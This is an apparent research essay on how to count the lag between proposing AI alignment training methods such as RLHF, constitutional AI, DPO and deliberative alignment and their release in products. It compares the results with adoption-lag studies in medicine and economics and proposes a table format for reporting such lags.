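These methods typically took seven months to reach a product if we count from their own proposals, but more than six years if we count the same releases from 2017. johnswentworth's upper bound of 18 months looks more than long enough by the first measure and far too short by the second.

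Someone could also treat all four as one family and count only its first deployment, which gives a single lag of 65 months. Or they could follow the core-element verdicts, under which constitutional AI and DPO are new methods but deliberative alignment is a version of constitutional AI. The lags are then 65, 3, 11 and 21 months, with a median of 16.

Other releases could reasonably be counted as the first adoption. OpenAI claimed in January 2022 that its alignment research had reached customers, and it did not credit deliberative alignment by name until it released the full o1 in December 2024. With those two dates, the lags are 55, 3, 11 and 0 months from the methods' own proposals, and 55, 69, 82 and 90 months from 2017. A small open model such as Zephyr might also count as adoption of DPO.

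| Counting rule | Releases in the first table | January 2022 for RLHF and full o1 | Zephyr for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own proposal, median | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Core-element verdicts, median | 16 | 17.5 | 13 |
| Nearest parent, median | 67 | 62 | 67 |
| All from 2017, median | 75.5 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| One family, first deployment only | 65 | 55 | 65 |

Choosing a different release moves these figures by ten months at most, while changing the starting date can move them by more than 68 months. The medians are stable partly because the disputed releases mostly have the longest or shortest lags in the list, but the means are less stable. RLHF's 65 months is itself counted from the parent proposal, since ChatGPT's training followed versions that researchers had adapted to text. The lag is 26 months if counted from the 2020 summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues. With that change, the median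 lag from each method's own proposal stays at 7 months, but the mean falls from 19 to about 9.

The counting rule also changes the direction of the trend. Measured from each method's own proposal, the lags in order of release are 65, 3, 11 and −3 months, so developers seem to be speeding up. Measured from 2017, the lags are 65, 69, 82 and 87 months, so developers seem to be slowing down. The second trend is an artefact, because when every lag starts on the same day, a later release must have a longer one.

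These four methods illustrate the effects but are far too few to estimate a typical lag for the field. Three companies account for all four, and each method is famous and reached a product.

### Methods disclosed after release

OpenAI has had lags more negative than the −3 months for deliberative alignment. In July 2024, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* announced a method for scoring answers against simple written rules and said the company had used it since the launch of GPT-4. GPT-4 launched in March 2023, so the lag is −16 months. Counting from the paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, dated November 2024, would make it −20. But OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report had already described classifiers that scored answers against a rubric. If those classifiers were an early version of the same method, as the company's wording implies, the first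 public description came out with the model and the lag is zero.

A negative lag doesn't show how quickly a company works. If $i$ is the date when its researchers had the idea, $d$ the date when it deployed the method and $p$ the date when it published the method, then

$$d-p=(d-i)-(p-i)$$

The first bracket is the time from idea to product, and the second is the time from idea to publication. If researchers deploy an idea after six months and publish it after 12, the lag is −6 months. A company that deploys a method after 18 months and publishes it after 24 has the same lag, even though it took three times as long to deploy. Outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart, because they don't know the date of the idea, $i$.

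Setting negative lags to zero doesn't help much, because they still count as very fast adoption. Leaving them out changes the sample. Excluding deliberative alignment, for example, raises the median lag for developers' own proposals from 7 to 11 months. It's better to list releases with negative lags separately and say how many there are.

### Proposals that are still waiting

Leaving out proposals that nobody has adopted yet makes the measured lag too short, and a strict rule counts more proposals as unadopted. In an invented example, developers adopted four of eight proposals, after 4, 10, 20 and 30 months. The other four remain unadopted after 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. The median of the four known lags is 15 months, but three of the unadopted proposals have already gone longer than that without adoption.

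The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, also uses the proposals still waiting to be adopted. At each adoption, it calculates the share of the proposals waiting at that time that remained unadopted, and multiplies these shares together.

| Month of adoption | Proposals waiting just before | Share remaining unadopted | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
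| 10 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

The proposal that has waited 12 months counts as waiting at months 4 and 10 but not at month 20, because nobody yet knows whether it will still be waiting then. The running product first falls below one half at month 30, so the estimated median is 30 months, twice the figure from the adopted proposals alone.

Now suppose developers had altered the methods they adopted at 20 and 30 months. Under a strict rule, those two adoptions don't count, and both proposals are still waiting, say after 40 and 50 months. If the waiting proposals are dropped, only the lags of 4 and 10 months remain, with a median of 7. Developers then look faster under the stricter rule, even though fewer of their adoptions count. With the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the share still waiting never falls below 75%, so there is no median yet.

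The estimator assumes that proposals with short records would be adopted at the same rate as the rest if they were tracked for longer. That's doubtful for alignment methods, because the newest proposals have the shortest records and developers may treat them differently. Some unadopted proposals also no longer have a realistic chance of adoption. Once OpenAI had a version of RLHF that worked on text, nobody was going to build a chatbot with the 2017 version, which used one-second clips. Under the strict reading, the estimator would still treat the 2017 version as a proposal that a company might adopt.

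The counting rule also changes the median lag for real proposals. Under the core-element reading, neither iterated amplification nor recursive reward modelling, both proposed in 2018, has a known deployment. Their lags are therefore unknown but above 90 months. Adding them to the four lags measured from each method's own proposal raises the median from 7 to 38 months, the midpoint of 11 and 65. Including SLiC-HF, which was proposed in May 2023 and also has no known deployment, gives a Kaplan–Meier median of 65 months.

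### Families and hindsight

The lags for the four methods are not independent evidence, because the methods share techniques and some share authors or a company. The lags also share a starting date when they are measured from 2017. Moving that date to 2012, when Akrour and colleagues published their earlier method, would lengthen all four by about five years.

An approximate formula from survey statistics gives the value of such a group. If $n$ observations all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry as much information about an average as

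$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With four lags and an assumed correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1.2. Someone could split the same family more finely, counting Meta's altered DPO and a length-adjusted DPO as methods of their own, until it supplied 12 lags. At the same correlation, those 12 would still be worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

Splitting also gives the most weight to whichever idea people have modified most. In a simple average, a family with 12 variants counts 12 times as much as an idea with one version. Giving each family a total weight of one avoids this, but someone still has to decide which variants belong to the same family.

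Hindsight affects which parents get into the sample, because people only look for the ancestors of products that exist. They trace ChatGPT back to the 2017 paper because ChatGPT was released. Suppose researchers publish 50 proposals in one year, and eight years later five of them have descendants in products, with an average lag of five years. Anyone who works backwards from the products will find only those five and conclude that ideas take five years to reach products. Someone with a new proposal would be wrong to plan on that figure, because the other 45 proposals still have no descendant in a product after eight years.

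A safer procedure is to choose the proposals before looking at what happened to them. For example, a researcher could follow every alignment method presented at one conference in 2018 and record the failures along with the successes.

### The 17-year figure in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to measure similar lags for decades, and people often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed the studies behind such figures. They found 23 papers, but few were comparable because the researchers had chosen different start and end points. Some measured from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to an official guideline, and only one paper measured the lag up to use in practice.

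Three of the sources arrived at 17 years in different ways. Balas and Boren added up the durations from separate studies of different stages between original research and use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to sale.

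Slote Morris and colleagues thought the agreement might come partly from the difficulty of measuring longer lags. Citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which caps the estimates. Balas and Boren's total of 17 years was also less exact than it looked, because one of the studies they added up had reported a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

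The assumed lag can greatly affect whether research seems worth funding. Slote Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British cardiovascular research returned 9% a year from health benefits alone, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return was 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25. The longest of these lags is 2.5 times the shortest, whereas the medians for the four alignment methods differ by a factor of more than ten.

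Medicine also has something like negative lags. For 25 years, doctors widely used lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks without evidence that it worked. Treatments can also come into use before any guideline recommends them, so a study that uses the guideline's date as the date of adoption will sometimes overstate the lag.

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) set out to measure lags more carefully. They followed seven treatments and policies for heart disease and mental health up to their introduction in the UK. A new drug often had one key study at each stage, but some psychological and social treatments had a series of related studies spread over many years, with no single start. They conceded that any starting point is "to some extent arbitrary".

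Their work on smoking shows how much the counting rule changes the measured lag. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence that smoking causes ill health, and a wider advertising ban came 54 years after that same evidence.

They had planned six case studies, but the one on cognitive behavioural therapy covered both depression and schizophrenia, so they presented it as two, with lags of 49 and 48 years. If smoking counts as 39 years, the seven cases average about 32 years. Counting the therapy as a single case of 49 years would lower the average to about 29.

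Hanney and colleagues responded by recording several dated markers for each treatment. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible markers to 11, preferring events that had a clear date, mattered for understanding delays, and were possible for researchers to find out about. The final list includes the start of a key study, its publication, patents, regulatory approval, first routine use and official guidelines.

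Using several markers can also show where stages overlap. In research on screening for aneurysms (dangerous swellings of an artery), a preliminary study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large trial began in 1989. Hanney and colleagues counted the preliminary stage as five years, whereas someone with only the study's start and publication dates would have counted seven.

They suggested keeping the term "time lag" for avoidable delay and calling the whole period "time elapsed", since checking that a treatment is safe takes time. They also warned that a delay that looks avoidable in hindsight may not have looked avoidable when nobody knew which line of research deserved priority. Both points apply to alignment. A company that tests a new training method for six months before release will have a longer lag than one that skips the tests, but its model will probably be safer.

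### What economists count as one technology

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags for technology in general. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35. The journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) put the average at 45.

These are averages over countries, so they don't measure how long it took for a technology to be first used anywhere. The estimated adoption date for steam and motor ships is 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and 1959 in Nigeria, 171 years after it. The nearest equivalent for an alignment method would be an average over all AI companies, including the slow ones. The first release by any company should come much sooner than that average.

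Comin and Hobijn define a technology as a group of production methods used to make one intermediate good or service. The first tractor starts a new technology, and later tractors are new versions of it. In their model, each technology begins at a date fixed in advance, and every later version belongs to it until the next technology arrives. This amounts to parent dating with a cut-off the researchers choose.

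Cars and trucks both date from 1885, when Gottlieb Daimler built a vehicle with an internal combustion engine, and passenger and cargo flights both date from the Wright brothers in 1903. But steelmaking with oxygen has its own date, 1950, even though it replaced older processes. The definition is practical because countries keep statistics on cars, not on each improvement to them. It doesn't settle hard cases, such as whether a cellphone is a new technology or a kind of telephone.

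The starting events also vary. For steamships the lag starts at a patent, for cars at a first working vehicle, and for electricity at the first commercial power station, which is already a deployment.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. It treated early cellphones and three later generations of mobile network as four separate technologies. The last column below applies parent dating to the paper's averages by adding the years between 1973 and each technology's own date.

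| Technology | Starting date | Years from own start | Years from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 26 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 35 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 38 |

Across successive cellphone generations, the measured lag falls from 14 years to 2 if each generation counts as a new technology, but rises from 14 years to 38 if they all count as versions of the cellphone. The trend for RLHF and its descendants reversed in the same way. If the cellphone itself counts as a version of the telephone, which dates from 1876, the cellphone's lag becomes 111 years.

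Part of the fall in the lag comes from a change in the starting event. The 1973 date is the first call from a portable phone, but the dates for the later generations are the launches of working networks, so their lags leave out all the development before launch.

Fink and colleagues gave each technology equal weight when they tested whether adoption had sped up. A technology with data from many countries therefore doesn't dominate the result, but mobile phones still count four times.

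Comin and Hobijn's estimates may not be independent either. They had 836 usable estimates but only 15 technologies, and differences between technologies alone explained 66% of the variation. If we use that share as the correlation in the formula above, the 836 estimates provide little more information about the lag of an average technology than 20 independent ones would. This rough calculation suggests that the 47-year average is much less certain than the number of estimates implies.

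They also found that technologies invented ten years later spread 4.3 years faster on average. This could be partly because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, and there is no estimate for countries that hadn't adopted it by 2003. But the trend was almost as steep before 1950, when the cut-off mattered much less, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain all of it.

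Impossible lags were a bigger problem for these studies than for alignment. Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, and they discarded the 394 of 1,278 estimates that put adoption more than ten years before the invention. They attributed these estimates to noisy or late-starting records, which is reasonable. However, noise can also make a lag much too long, and they set no matching cut-off for long lags, so their average may be too high. The negative lags in alignment come from real releases, so discarding them as errors would be a mistake.

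Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe the "usage lag", a measure that needs no invention date. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. For AI, one could measure how long after the first company each other company began using a method. One would not have to choose which earlier proposal the method came from, but would still have to decide whether two companies' versions were the same method.

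Comin and Mestieri also distinguish between having a technology and using it heavily. Traditional measures count a firm as an adopter even if only one of its workers uses the new machine. Dates of first release have the same weakness, because they count DPO as adopted whether it is one short stage of a model's training or most of it.

### How to report a lag

An adoption lag is much more useful when readers can recompute it under a different rule. For that they need both proposal dates, the release, a short list of what changed, and the range of lags that the different rules produce. The four methods would look like this:

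| Release | Parent proposal | Variant proposal | Elements changed | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | RLHF, June 2017 | RLHF for summaries, September 2020 | Starting model, timing of labels, drift penalty | 26 to 65 |
| Claude, March 2023 | RLHF, June 2017 | Constitutional AI, December 2022 | AI judges harm, training on revised answers | 3 to 69 |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | RLHF, June 2017 | DPO, May 2023 | Direct training on comparisons, no reinforcement learning | 11 to 82 |
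| o1-preview, September 2024 | Constitutional AI, December 2022 (influence unknown) | Deliberative alignment, December 2024 | Model learns the rules and reasons about them | −3 to 21, or 87 from RLHF |

SLiC-HF, which has not yet been adopted, would appear as "more than 42 months". Anyone who averages the entries should state the counting rule used, give the result under at least one other rule, and report how many separate families the methods come from and how many proposals have not yet been adopted.

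The format can't settle a dispute about lineage, but it keeps the dispute from affecting the recorded dates. From the last row, Chan could get a lag of 21 months and Barak a lag of −3 months.
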